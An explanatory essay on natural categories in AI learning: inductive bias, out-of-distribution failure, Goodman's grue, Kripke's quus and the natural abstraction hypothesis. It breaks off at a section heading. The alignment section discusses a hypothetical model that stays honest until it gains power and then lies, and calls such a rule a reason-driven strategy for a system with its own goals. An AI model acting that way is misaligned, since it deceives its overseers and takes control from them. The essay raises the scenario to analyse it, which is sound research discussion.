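# Natural categories for AI systems: why it is hard to give an AI the concepts we mean

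## Why examples do not settle a category

A category, or concept, is a rule that sorts possible things into members and non-members. "Oak" is a category, and so is "anything that is either an oak or a teaspoon in Denmark". "Oak" is a natural category because its members have so much in common that someone who has seen only the leaf can predict the acorns, the bark and the wood. The oak-or-teaspoon category has an arbitrary boundary, and its members share little beyond falling inside it. Such a category is usually called "gerrymandered", after the oddly shaped electoral districts that politicians draw for their own advantage.

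Most current AI systems learn their categories from examples rather than from written definitions. To build a system that recognises tumours or spam emails, programmers collect examples and run a training procedure that adjusts a neural network (a very large mathematical function with many tunable numbers) until its outputs match the examples. The people who chose the examples had a category in mind, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the network learns the same one. This matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because the effect of an instruction not to harm anyone depends on what the system counts as harm. Researchers disagree about how far AI systems and people will come to share categories, and about whether "harm" or "person" would be among the shared ones.

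### Counting the categories that fit

We can represent every possible thing as a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute. A category is then a boundary in that space, with its members inside. Learning a category from labelled examples means choosing one boundary from all those that put the labelled points on the correct side.

Suppose things differ only in whether they are red, round, large and heavy. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of thing. A category can include or leave out each kind independently, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible categories. A teacher labels eight of the kinds as inside or outside the intended category. Each label halves the number of categories that fit, leaving 256. For any unlabelled kind, such as a large, heavy, red cube, 128 of these categories include it and 128 leave it out. Unless the learner has some reason to favour certain categories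 over others, the labels therefore give it no information about the unlabelled kinds. Even after fifteen labels, two categories still fit, one that includes the sixteenth kind and one that leaves it out.

The number of possible categories grows very quickly as attributes are added. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) considers things described by forty yes-or-no attributes, or five bytes of data each. Forty attributes allow over a trillion kinds of thing and 2^(trillion) categories. A learner open to all of those categories would have to see every kind of thing before it could say which ones belonged. Even a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 yes-or-no attributes.

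Now restrict the learner. Allow it only rules that join requirements with "and", such as "red and round" or "large, heavy and not red". Each of the four attributes can be required, forbidden or ignored, which makes 3^4 = 81 rules, and one more for the empty category that includes nothing. If the teacher has "red and round" in mind, four well-chosen examples are enough:

| Example | Label | "And" rules that still fit | Categories of any sort that still fit |
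|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 82 | 65,536 |
| red, round, large, heavy | yes | 16 | 32,768 |
| red, round, not large, not heavy | yes | 4 | 16,384 |
| not red, round, large, heavy | no | 2 | 8,192 |
| red, not round, large, heavy | no | 1 | 4,096 |

The two positive examples differ in every irrelevant attribute, which shows that size and weight do not matter. Each negative example changes one relevant attribute to show that it matters. Goldman and Kearns (1992) give this method in *On the Complexity of Teaching* and prove that no shorter sequence is enough. For a rule that uses *r* of *n* attributes, a teacher needs *r* + 2 examples, or *n* + 1 if that is fewer. So "red and round" would still take four examples if objects had forty attributes. A teacher who chooses examples carelessly needs more. Eight things that are not red, all labelled "no", leave 28 of the 82 rules possible.

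A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the data. Here the bias is the restriction to "and" rules, which excludes 65,454 categories before the teacher gives any labels. The labels rule out the other 81. But if the teacher means "red *or* round", this bias is wrong, because no "and" rule is correct. If the learner sees a large, heavy, red cube and a small, light, green ball, both labelled "yes", the only rule left is the one that includes everything. A green cube labelled "no" then rules that one out too, and the learner has no rule that fits.

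### The bias of real networks

A big enough neural network can represent practically any category, yet it does not fail as the unrestricted learner above does. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is because networks have a soft inductive bias, meaning that they exclude no solution but favour simpler ones among those that fit. His running example is fitting a polynomial of very high order, with a heavier penalty on each higher term. The polynomial could pass through any set of points, but given points on a straight line, it comes out as a straight line, because that fits the data with the smallest penalty.

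*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on real networks that closely resembles the counting example. The researchers used seven yes-or-no inputs, which give 128 possible cases, and labelled 64 of them. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any such set of labels. A learner that picked among these rules at random did no better than chance on the other 64 cases, as the arithmetic implies. An ordinary network did well if the rule behind the labels was simple. The researchers then weakened the network's preference for simplicity by drawing its starting values from a wider range, and it did much worse on simple rules. On very complex rules, both the original and the altered network did badly.

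Their explanation is that the number of possible rules grows exponentially with complexity, so the complicated rules that fit always vastly outnumber the simple ones. In the ordinary network, the chance of landing on any particular rule falls with its complexity at about the same rate, so the two effects cancel. The weakened network still favoured the very simplest rules by a factor of about 10^25 over the average rule, but that was not enough to offset the number of complicated ones. This is decent evidence that the preference for simplicity makes the learning work, since the experimenters varied the preference itself. But the experiment concerns small networks and small rules, and it counts a rule as "simple" if a standard compression method can describe it briefly, regardless of whether a person would find it natural.

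### Why a test from the same source does not help

Engineers have a standard check on what a network has learned. They hold back some of the labelled examples, train on the rest, and score the network on the part it has never seen. There is good mathematics behind this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, sets out the central theorem, which Leslie Valiant proved in 1984. Suppose that the correct rule is one of |H| rules that the learner will consider. Then

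m = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

randomly drawn examples are enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits them all will be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of future cases. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. For "and" rules over forty attributes, 90% accuracy with 95% confidence takes about 470 examples. For a learner open to every category, the formula asks for some 7.6 trillion, about seven times as many as there are kinds of thing.

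The theorem's guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning the same source with the same mix. Aaronson considers this condition the theorem's most serious drawback, and compares the learner to a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems. The guarantee does not cover "out of distribution" cases, which differ in kind from the training examples.

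Suppose all the examples come from one toy factory, where everything red is a ball and every ball is red, so it makes only eight of the sixteen kinds. The teacher labels all eight, "yes" for the red balls and "no" for the rest. Three of the 82 rules fit these labels: "red", "round", and "red and round". All three will score 100% on a test of held-back toys, however large, because those toys come from the same factory. So will all 256 unrestricted categories that fit the labels, including the absurd ones. The three rules give different answers for red cubes and green balls, which the factory doesn't make.

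The best-known illustration is a story about tanks. In Yudkowsky's version, from *Magical Categories* (2008), the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks in a forest and 100 of forest alone, trained the network on half of each, and found that it classified all the others correctly. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect the difference in weather.

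Yudkowsky adds that the story may not be true, and it probably isn't. The writer Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of versions and found no original source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the army, which photographs were sunny, and whether the network had detected clouds, shadows or differences in how the film was developed. The most likely source is a suggestion by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, after a talk on tank recognition in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, he had suggested that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. He did not report that anyone confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall did run a tank-recognition project at Philco-Ford at about that time, but they reported no such failure in their 1964 paper, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well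 enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

Gwern also thinks the story exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely brighten, darken and crop their training images at random, which would keep a network from relying on brightness, and classifiers tested on a new collection of photographs usually get worse without becoming useless. In one comparison from 2011, a car detector's accuracy fell from 57% to 36%. That seems a fair correction about how often networks fail completely, but it does not affect the toy factory argument, and similar cases have been documented. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they already suspect.

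The ink marks are in one respect an easier problem than the red balls, because a careful engineer can find the fault in the data. The marks reflect a doctor's suspicion, which may rest on things that the photograph does not show, so a network that uses the ink scores higher on the test than one that looks only at the skin. D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in cases where the intended rule and the unintended one score equally well, so that chance determines which one the network learns. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values. The networks performed almost equally well on held-out examples but diverged on stress tests, which are sets of inputs built to differ from the training data in some chosen respect. This happened in every application the researchers tried, including image recognition,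 medical imaging and the analysis of health records. Their remedy is to run more stress tests, the equivalent of finding some red cubes, but this works only for differences that someone has thought of.

### Three separate questions

The example of the sixteen kinds was too easy in one respect, because teacher and learner shared the same four attributes from the start. An image classifier receives pixels, and no pixel records whether a tank is there. The presence of a tank is a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity in a model that is not observed but explains what is observed. Here it explains a dark shape with a barrel and tracks. The weather is another latent, and it explains the brightness. A network has to form its own latents in training. A mind's ontology is the whole set of things and properties it uses to model the world. A learner with a different ontology, one that started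 from attributes other than "red" and "round", would have a different list of short rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented colour, "grue".

Once a network has latents of its own, "did it learn the category?" is too vague to answer, because it combines three questions. The first is whether the AI has the concept at all: whether anything inside the tank network tracks tanks, or whether it registers only brightness. The second is whether the concept has the right boundary in new cases. A network might track tanks well in a forest but count a plywood decoy as a tank, or miss a tank half buried in sand. The third is whether the AI acts on the concept. A network could contain an accurate latent for tanks and still sound its alarm based on the clouds, because the clouds predicted the correct answer just as well during training.

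A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The network in the story could have sorted the hundred photographs correctly with no concept of a tank, with a concept that failed outside the forest, or with an excellent concept that it did not use. The repairs would also differ. A network without the concept needs different training data, while one that has the concept but doesn't use it needs engineers to connect that concept to the alarm. Even that may not be enough if they connect the wrong concept. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has an exact concept of a human smile and manufactures smiles because it was built to produce them.

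## What makes a category natural

Most modern accounts of what makes "oak" a more natural category than "oak or Danish teaspoon" respond to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman set out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) and called the new riddle of induction.

### Green and grue

*Crash Course on Naturalness* (Sider 2024) defines Goodman's invented colour, grue. An object is grue if and only if it is either green and first observed before the year 3000, or blue and not first observed before the year 3000. An object does not have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green and was first observed before 3000, so it is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first observed in 3001 would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

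Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning that people can properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. He wanted to know why "grue" is not projectible.

"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date, but whether a definition needs a date depends on which words the language already has. Suppose a community has no words for green or blue, only "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" describes things that are blue and first observed before 3000, or green and not first observed before then.

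| Starting from green and blue | Starting from grue and bleen |
|---|---|
| grue = green and first observed before 3000, or blue and not | green = grue and first observed before 3000, or bleen and not |
| bleen = blue and first observed before 3000, or green and not | blue = bleen and first observed before 3000, or grue and not |

The columns have the same form. For these speakers, the definition of "green" includes a date, so if they choose the simpler hypothesis, they will expect blue emeralds in 3001.

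The learner that considers only "and" rules about red, round, large and heavy things has the same problem. We can replace its attribute "round" with "matching", where a thing matches if it is both red and round or neither. The new attributes still distinguish all sixteen kinds of thing. The learner can now express "matching" in one word, which it could not express before. But it can no longer express "round", because a thing is now round if it is both red and matching or neither, and no "and" rule can express that.

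The same trick works on whole theories. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that anyone can define a new quantity, Ξ, so that an entire theory can be written as Ξ = 0. One way is to rewrite each law as a quantity that should equal zero, then define Ξ as the sum of the squares of these quantities. A theory full of arbitrary exceptions then looks as simple as Newton's. Scorzato proposes to compare theories only in formulations whose basic quantities we can measure directly, where a measurement gives a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. Ξ generally fails that test. The proposal depends heavily on what counts as direct measurement, which a grue speaker might dispute. Scorzato notes that no solution has wide acceptance seventy years after Goodman's book.

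Aaronson doesn't claim to solve the riddle either, but he argues that the choice of starting words matters less as learning problems get larger. A grue speaker can define "green" once and use the definition from then on, so the inconvenient vocabulary adds a roughly fixed amount to the length of a description, however complicated the thing described. With emeralds, the choice can still decide the answer, because the hypotheses are so short that the added length is most of the total. For Aaronson, the remaining puzzle is why green fits the structure of the world better than grue does, and he thinks this is more a question about the world than about language.

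Goodman's own answer was based on how people have used words. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, so "green" is better entrenched, and when two hypotheses conflict we should project the better entrenched predicate. A new scientific term such as "quark" is a hard case because it has no record, so Goodman let new terms inherit entrenchment from older, related ones. The main objection is that entrenchment records a habit. Entrenchment explains why we expect green emeralds, but it gives no reason to think a community with the opposite habit would be wrong. It also offers little help with a machine that learns from pixels, which has no history of human predictions to draw on, though a model trained on human writing does learn our habits from the text.

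### Similarity

W.V. Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that a learner needs some standard of similarity before it can learn anything, because any new case resembles the old ones in some respect. Humans start with an innate standard, and a natural kind is, roughly, a group of things that are similar by a good standard. Evolution explains why the innate standard works as well as it does, because animals that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones left fewer descendants.

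Our innate sense of similarity can mislead us about which things belong together. The marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but it is more closely related to the kangaroo. Quine accepted this and said that science gradually replaces our innate standards with better ones. A more serious difficulty is that evolution cannot have favoured green over grue for giving better predictions. All our ancestors lived before 3000, when any green emerald they saw was also grue, so any who expected grue emeralds would have done just as well as those who expected green ones.

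Quine never found a satisfactory analysis of similarity. *Conceptual spaces* (Scholz and Vosgerau, 2025) examines the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's attempt to provide one using geometry. Colours, for example, occupy a space with dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness, and researchers work out the distances from people's judgments of how alike two colours look. Gärdenfors proposes that a natural property must be a convex region of such a space, meaning that everything between any two points in the region is also in it. Green is a convex region. To place grue, we have to add a dimension for time, and the region then splits into a green part before 3000 and a blue part after it. This region is not convex, because a turquoise thing, which is not grue, lies halfway between a green thing first seen in 2999 and a blue thing first seen in 3001.

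Gärdenfors saw that anyone could make a favourite property convex by choosing a suitable space. He replies that evolution has adapted the spaces people actually have to the world, which brings back Quine's difficulty. Scholz and Vosgerau offer orcs as a counterexample. People learn the concept of an orc easily, and it probably meets the geometric criterion as well as "dog" does, yet there are no orcs. They conclude that convexity measures how economical a concept is for a human mind, not how natural it is. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn about AI from convexity. People will find a concept easy if it is compact in the space of human similarity judgments, but a machine's space may have a different shape.

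### Mechanisms and definitions

According to Richard Boyd, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism makes them do so. Tigers have stripes, eat meat and give birth to live young, and these properties stay together because tigers descend from common ancestors and breed with one another. No single property is required, so a white tiger is still a tiger. The cluster can also change over generations as the species evolves.

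This explains why you can predict an oak's acorns from its leaf. The mathematics of natural latents is an attempt to make this kind of prediction exact. It also explains John Stuart Mill's observation, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, that white things don't form a natural kind, because they have nothing important in common except their colour.

Boyd's definition doesn't settle how broad a kind should be, because the world contains mechanisms at every scale. Some hold together the properties of Siberian tigers, others those of all tigers or all mammals. According to Scholz and Vosgerau, Boyd came to tie kinds to the needs of particular scientific disciplines and to accept that there are several legitimate ways to divide up nature. This fits how biologists work, but it means that two competent minds with different interests could divide the same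 animals differently.

David Lewis wanted to rank properties by how natural they are, in a way that did not depend on anyone's interests. He began with perfectly natural properties, the fundamental ones that physics tries to list, such as charge and mass. He held that every other fact depends entirely on which things have these properties and how those things are related. One property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. For instance, "next to something charged" is more natural than "next to an uncharged thing that is next to something charged".

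Lewis's ranking breaks the symmetry between green and grue because the world fixes the language in which we measure a definition's length. It also blocks the trick with Ξ, a version of which Lewis himself noticed. The best-known objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to a 1995 paper by Sider, is that both "green" and "grue" may need infinitely long definitions in terms of particles and their charges. They would then rank as equally natural. Many philosophers keep length of definition only as a rule of thumb.

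On familiar categories the accounts come apart:

| | Similarity (Quine, Gärdenfors) | Mechanism (Boyd) | Short definition (Lewis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | Nobody perceives electrons, so innate similarity is no help; scientific standards are needed | All electrons are alike, but no further mechanism keeps them so | Extremely natural: a few values of charge, mass and spin |
| Tiger | Natural: tigers look and behave alike | The model case | An immense definition, perhaps an infinite one |
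| Chair | Doubtful: chairs share a use more than a look, and Gärdenfors admits that functions are hard for his theory | A loose cluster that human bodies and furniture makers maintain | Immense, with a reference to sitting |
| Money | Doubtful: shells, coins and bank balances look nothing alike | A good cluster: people accept money because they expect others to | Immense, with a reference to beliefs |

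Scholz and Vosgerau deny that money is an objective category, since nothing is money unless people have certain beliefs about it. Yet someone who learns that cigarettes have become money in a prison can predict a good deal about how prisoners will treat them. A category can therefore depend on minds and still support predictions. An AI that has to predict people would have good reason to learn the category of money, though it would have less reason if it had to predict only physical events.

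The accounts differ even more sharply on moral categories. Some philosophers think goodness is a basic feature of reality, and they could count it as perfectly natural, like electric charge. Everyone else who uses Lewis's ranking would probably place "good" far down it.

### One ranking or several

Lewis gave naturalness many roles. Things that share natural properties are similar, natural properties figure in the laws of nature, and they are the ones it is rational to project. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, see little point in arguing over whether some properties "really" are more natural than others, because the two sides may only be using the word differently. They ask how many of Lewis's roles any single ranking of properties could fill. They take no side, but on their approach a sceptic has to find roles that need different rankings.

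One conflict is between short definitions and similarity. Suppose we measure how unlike two things are by adding up the naturalness of every property that one has and the other lacks. Suppose also that one triangle has sides of 1, 1 and 1 metres, a second has sides of 1, 1 and 1.01, and a third has sides of 1, 1 and 1.1. "Equilateral" is a much more natural property than "having one side 1.01 times as long as the other two", so the measure may put the first triangle further from the second than the second is from the third, though few people could tell the first two apart by eye.

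Another conflict is that the categories most natural in Lewis's sense are not always the easiest to generalise about. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, points out that we generalise easily about colours, although colours have no place in basic physics. Electrons are about as natural as anything can be in Lewis's sense, but someone who measured one electron's mass without knowing that electrons are a fundamental kind would have no good reason to expect the next one to have the same mass.

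Jade presents a similar difficulty, because the word covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which suggests that "jade" is less natural than "turquoise". But before the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered in the nineteenth century that there were two minerals, it would have been odd to generalise more cautiously about jade than about turquoise.

These cases make it doubtful that any one ranking does everything Lewis wanted, though several rankings could each be objective. The prediction that advanced AI will "find the natural categories" is therefore ambiguous. A system could be very good at finding the properties that appear in physical laws and still generalise about colours or people in ways that surprise us.

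### Which concept does a system have?

Even if we agreed that "green" is more natural than "grue", we would still need a way to tell which one a particular speaker or machine was using, and there are well-known arguments that no evidence could settle this.

Saul Kripke put one of them in terms of arithmetic, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Define a function called "quus":

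x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Goodman's riddle was about what to expect of emeralds, whereas Kripke's is about what a speaker means. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. Every sum this person has done fits addition, but it also fits quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant addition by "plus" all along, so that the right answer is 125 and not 5. He concludes that no fact about the person's past use of the word settles what it meant.

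The speaker's disposition to say 125 before anyone asked does not show that 125 is correct, because people are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and nobody has any disposition about numbers too long to read. We would still need to know which dispositions count as correct, which was the original question. Kripke's answer is that an extension of a rule counts as correct if it survives a community's practice of checking and correcting. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly holds that the norms of language come from its social function. Barman and colleagues observe that a living community judges what a speaker says, while a model under test is judged only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments.

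They also report an experiment in which models that had learned addition on numbers up to a certain length were almost perfect within that range, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it. Barman and colleagues take this as support for Kripke's challenge. It is good evidence that these models had not learned a general procedure for addition. But it also shows that further testing can distinguish rules that fit the same training examples, at least when someone knows which cases to test. Kripke's sceptic makes the much stronger claim that no amount of testing could distinguish them.

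Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion about whole languages. Suppose that words get their meanings from certain sentences we hold true, so that any assignment of meanings that makes those sentences true is correct. Imagine a world that contains only a hen, a pond and a stone, and suppose we hold three sentences true: there is exactly one hen, every hen is an animal, and no stone is an animal. All three are still true if "hen" and "animal" both refer to the pond and "stone" refers to the hen.

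Sider gives the general argument. If our beliefs are consistent with the sentences that fix our meanings, there is a mathematical model, a collection of abstract objects, in which all of them are true. If one such model contains as many objects as the physical world, we can pair each abstract object with a physical one and let every word refer to the physical partners of whatever it referred to in the model. The pairing preserves every overlap and inclusion between categories, so the same sentences are true of the physical objects. Practically any consistent set of beliefs about physics would then be true on some "correct" interpretation. Adding the sentence "'hen' refers to hens" doesn't rule out these interpretations, because we can reinterpret that sentence too.

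Lewis found this absurd and concluded that something besides the truth of our sentences must constrain what they mean. He proposed that natural properties are better candidates for meaning than unnatural ones. An interpretation has to fit how people use their words, and among those that fit, the better ones assign more natural meanings. "Green" therefore means green, and "plus" means addition. Philosophers call this reference magnetism.

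The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest version from Dorr and Hawthorne, which requires no theory of meaning. If there are intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, they are far more likely to have a word for triangles than one for figures with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as any other. The same argument gives some reason to expect machines to share our more natural concepts.

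Weatherson argues that the usual reading of Lewis, on which meaning is use plus naturalness, is a rule of thumb rather than the full theory. In the full theory, naturalness first affects what it is rational to believe. Someone who has seen many green emeralds has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue. Under the principle of charity, we interpret people as having reasonable beliefs, so we credit this person with the belief about green. What people believe and intend then fixes what their words mean. Lewis left these steps out of his reply to Putnam because he was arguing on Putnam's terms.

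The correction matters for AI because it shows how much the reply depends on an assumption about the speaker. We interpret "green" as green because we assume the speaker generalises sensibly, by roughly our standards. That is a safe assumption about another person, but we often can't make it about a neural network, because whether the network generalises as we do is what we are trying to find out.

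We do have other evidence. Chalmers (2025) recalls in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Donald Davidson's version of this project allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. For an AI, those facts include its internal mechanisms, which engineers can examine. A network that applied "grue" to newly found stones would need some part that responded to the date. Engineers could look for that part, or change the date in the input and see what happened. Kripke's sceptic would ask how we know that the part responds to dates and not to some contrived variant of dates, but the same doubt applies to every measuring instrument.

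### Does the puzzle make alignment impossible?

In the January 2025 Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that puzzles of this kind rule out reliable alignment. A language model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test result before that moment fits both rules, so no research could have shown which one the model had learned. The date has since passed without any AI taking power, which eliminates the second rule, but infinitely many similar rules with later dates remain.

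The argument proves too much, because it applies equally to people and medicines. A colleague who has been honest for twenty years may be following the rule "be honest until noon on 1 January 2030", and aspirin may relieve headaches only until then. We don't conclude that the colleague and aspirin are unreliable. If "reliable" means that the evidence excludes every alternative, nothing is reliable. In the sense engineers and doctors use, the existence of grue-like alternatives doesn't show that AI is unreliable.

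Arvan's own remedy has the same problem. He says we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only the way we get it from people, through police, military force and social incentives. But our evidence that people respond to incentives is equally consistent with their responding only until some future date.

Arvan might answer that people are a special case, because we know from our own minds and our shared biology roughly how other people generalise. That is a real reason to trust a new colleague more than a new kind of machine. But it rests on facts about people and machines, which researchers can investigate, and Goodman's logic does not strengthen it. Arvan has also argued that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because misaligned rules so heavily outnumber aligned ones. That would follow only if training picked among the rules at random, and the experiments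 by Mingard and colleagues show that it does not, even in small networks.

Part of the argument holds even without the date. "Tell the truth until I have power" is short, and a system with its own goals would have a reason to follow it, so the rule isn't arbitrary like grue. Honesty would keep people's trust for as long as the system needed it. Scientific American's article points out that no safety test has put a language model in actual control of humanity, so researchers have to extrapolate from simulations. How far they can trust the extrapolation depends on which rules training favours and what they can find inside the network.

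## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its mathematics

There may be few sets of concepts that work well for predicting the world, which is one reason to expect familiar concepts inside a neural network. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that discards most of the detail and keeps what matters for predicting it. The hypothesis combines three claims: systems in the world can be predicted well from summaries far smaller than the systems themselves; many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same summaries; and ordinary human concepts such as "tree" are among those summaries.

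A computer illustrates the first claim. Huge numbers of electrons move through its chips, but an engineer can predict almost everything of interest from the voltages at certain points. A programmer can usually ignore the voltages too and think about ones and zeros. The usual argument for the second claim is that the effects of most details don't reach far enough to matter to anyone. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not about each of the cat's hairs, because noise swamps the effects of a single hair before they reach the mouse. An animal or machine with quite different aims would have the same reason to track the cat and ignore the hairs.

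Both examples appear in a long critical review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), *Natural Abstractions*, which splits the hypothesis into finer claims. Some of these could be true while others are false:

| Claim | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The world abstracts well | Voltages predict what a chip will do | Tiny details could regularly decide large outcomes |
| Minds draw on one small stock of abstractions | Observers of a gear may track its speed, mass or temperature, but none tracks the jitter of one atom | Each kind of mind could discard different details |
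| The stock is roughly discrete | Minds track a gear's speed and its temperature, and not some weighted sum of the two | Abstractions could shade into one another, so that two minds' nearest concepts differ slightly |
| A general-purpose mind can learn any of them | Someone who has never seen snow learns the concept from a few examples | An AI could use abstractions that people cannot grasp |
| People and AI systems both use them | Some image-generating networks have an internal representation of trees | Human concepts could depend on peculiarities of human minds |

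Chan and colleagues separate these claims about minds from a further claim, that we can define natural abstractions mathematically as information that a system stores in many places. For example, you can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but you can't work out the velocity of one atom from a patch on the other side of the gear. The claims about minds could be right even if this definition is wrong.

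### Why every predictor of a gas ends up with the same facts

The clearest case for the hypothesis is a gas in a sealed box, which Wentworth (2025) discusses in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. An observer measures the positions and velocities of the molecules with some small error. Each collision multiplies the error, because a slightly different angle of impact sends the molecules off in noticeably different directions, so the error grows exponentially. Suppose each collision makes it ten times larger. An observer who knew the velocities to thirty decimal places would have no accurate decimal places left after thirty collisions, which a molecule of ordinary air goes through in a few billionths of a second. Knowing the velocities to sixty decimal places would only double that time.

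Collisions move energy between molecules without changing the total, no molecule leaves, and the box keeps its size. After a short time, the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are the only facts about the original state that still help predict how the gas will move. The best possible prediction is then the standard statistical distribution for a gas with those three values. A superintelligent observer would face the same limit as a human physicist, because the argument depends almost entirely on the gas rather than on the observer.

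This seems right for gases, but the argument depends on chaos that quickly destroys nearly all the detail, and on a short list of quantities that are conserved. An oak has no such list. The arrangement of its branches lasts for decades, and different observers could have good reasons to remember different parts of it.

Wentworth's earlier Telephone theorem applies to any chain of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, as in the children's game where players whisper a message down a line. In the long run, any information about the start of the chain that survives must be carried by a quantity that distant variables share exactly.

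### Mediation and redundancy

The Telephone theorem describes only the limit of an infinitely long chain, so it does not directly cover ordinary objects at ordinary distances. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a definition that works for finite systems and tolerates small errors. The definition starts with two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated chunks of the gas.

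A latent M is a mediator if it accounts for everything the two parts have to do with each other. Once you know M, learning about one part gives you no further help in predicting the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M)

A latent R is redundant if you can work it out from either part alone. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is one that meets both conditions. The temperature of the gas comes very close to meeting them. You can estimate it from either chunk, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in the other.

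Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A complete list of the positions and velocities in both chunks is a mediator, since it leaves nothing to predict, but it is not redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from one chunk. The answer to "is the gas hotter than 20 degrees?" is redundant but does not mediate. If you know only that the answer is yes, learning that one chunk is at 90 degrees still helps you a lot in predicting the other.

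If X₁ is a leaf and X₂ is an acorn from the same tree, the definition captures much of what makes "oak" a natural category. A botanist can recognise an oak from either, so "oak" is redundant. But it is only roughly a mediator, because oaks differ in species and health. A diseased leaf may predict a poor acorn even when you know the tree is an oak. A latent that fully explained the connection between leaf and acorn would have to describe the individual tree.

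One commenter on Wentworth's update complains that the theory lumps together things that seem importantly different, such as a particular rigid body and a category like "tree". The same definition can yield either one, depending on what we take the parts to be. To get the category "oak", let X₁ be one large group of oaks and X₂ another. You can estimate the typical shape of an oak leaf from either group, and once you know the general facts about oaks, you can learn little more about the second group from the first.

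Many pairs of things have no exact natural latent. Two coins that land the same way three times out of four are an example. Every combination of heads and tails sometimes occurs, so the only function of the first coin that always equals a function of the second is a constant. A constant can't serve as a mediator here because it doesn't explain why the coins tend to agree. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either part and the parts are otherwise unrelated. Few interesting cases meet this condition, so the approximate version of the theory matters more in practice.

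### Why a mediator fixes a redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant latent over the same parts. Their proof uses diagrams and covers any number of parts, including cases where the conditions hold only approximately. For two parts, exact conditions and a discrete latent, a few lines of ordinary probability are enough to prove the theorem.

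Let M be a mediator and R a redundant latent, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Suppose M has the value m, and let p be the probability, given m, that R has some particular value r. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given m, so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). The probability that both of them equal r is therefore p × p. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal to each other, so the probability that both equal r is also just p. Hence

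p² = p

and p must be 0 or 1. This holds for every value r, so given m, one value of R is certain and the rest are impossible. Knowing M is enough to know R.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in both directions. It is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains at least as much information. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other one. If two people each find a natural latent over the same two parts, each can calculate the other's, as people can convert between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

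### Translating between two minds

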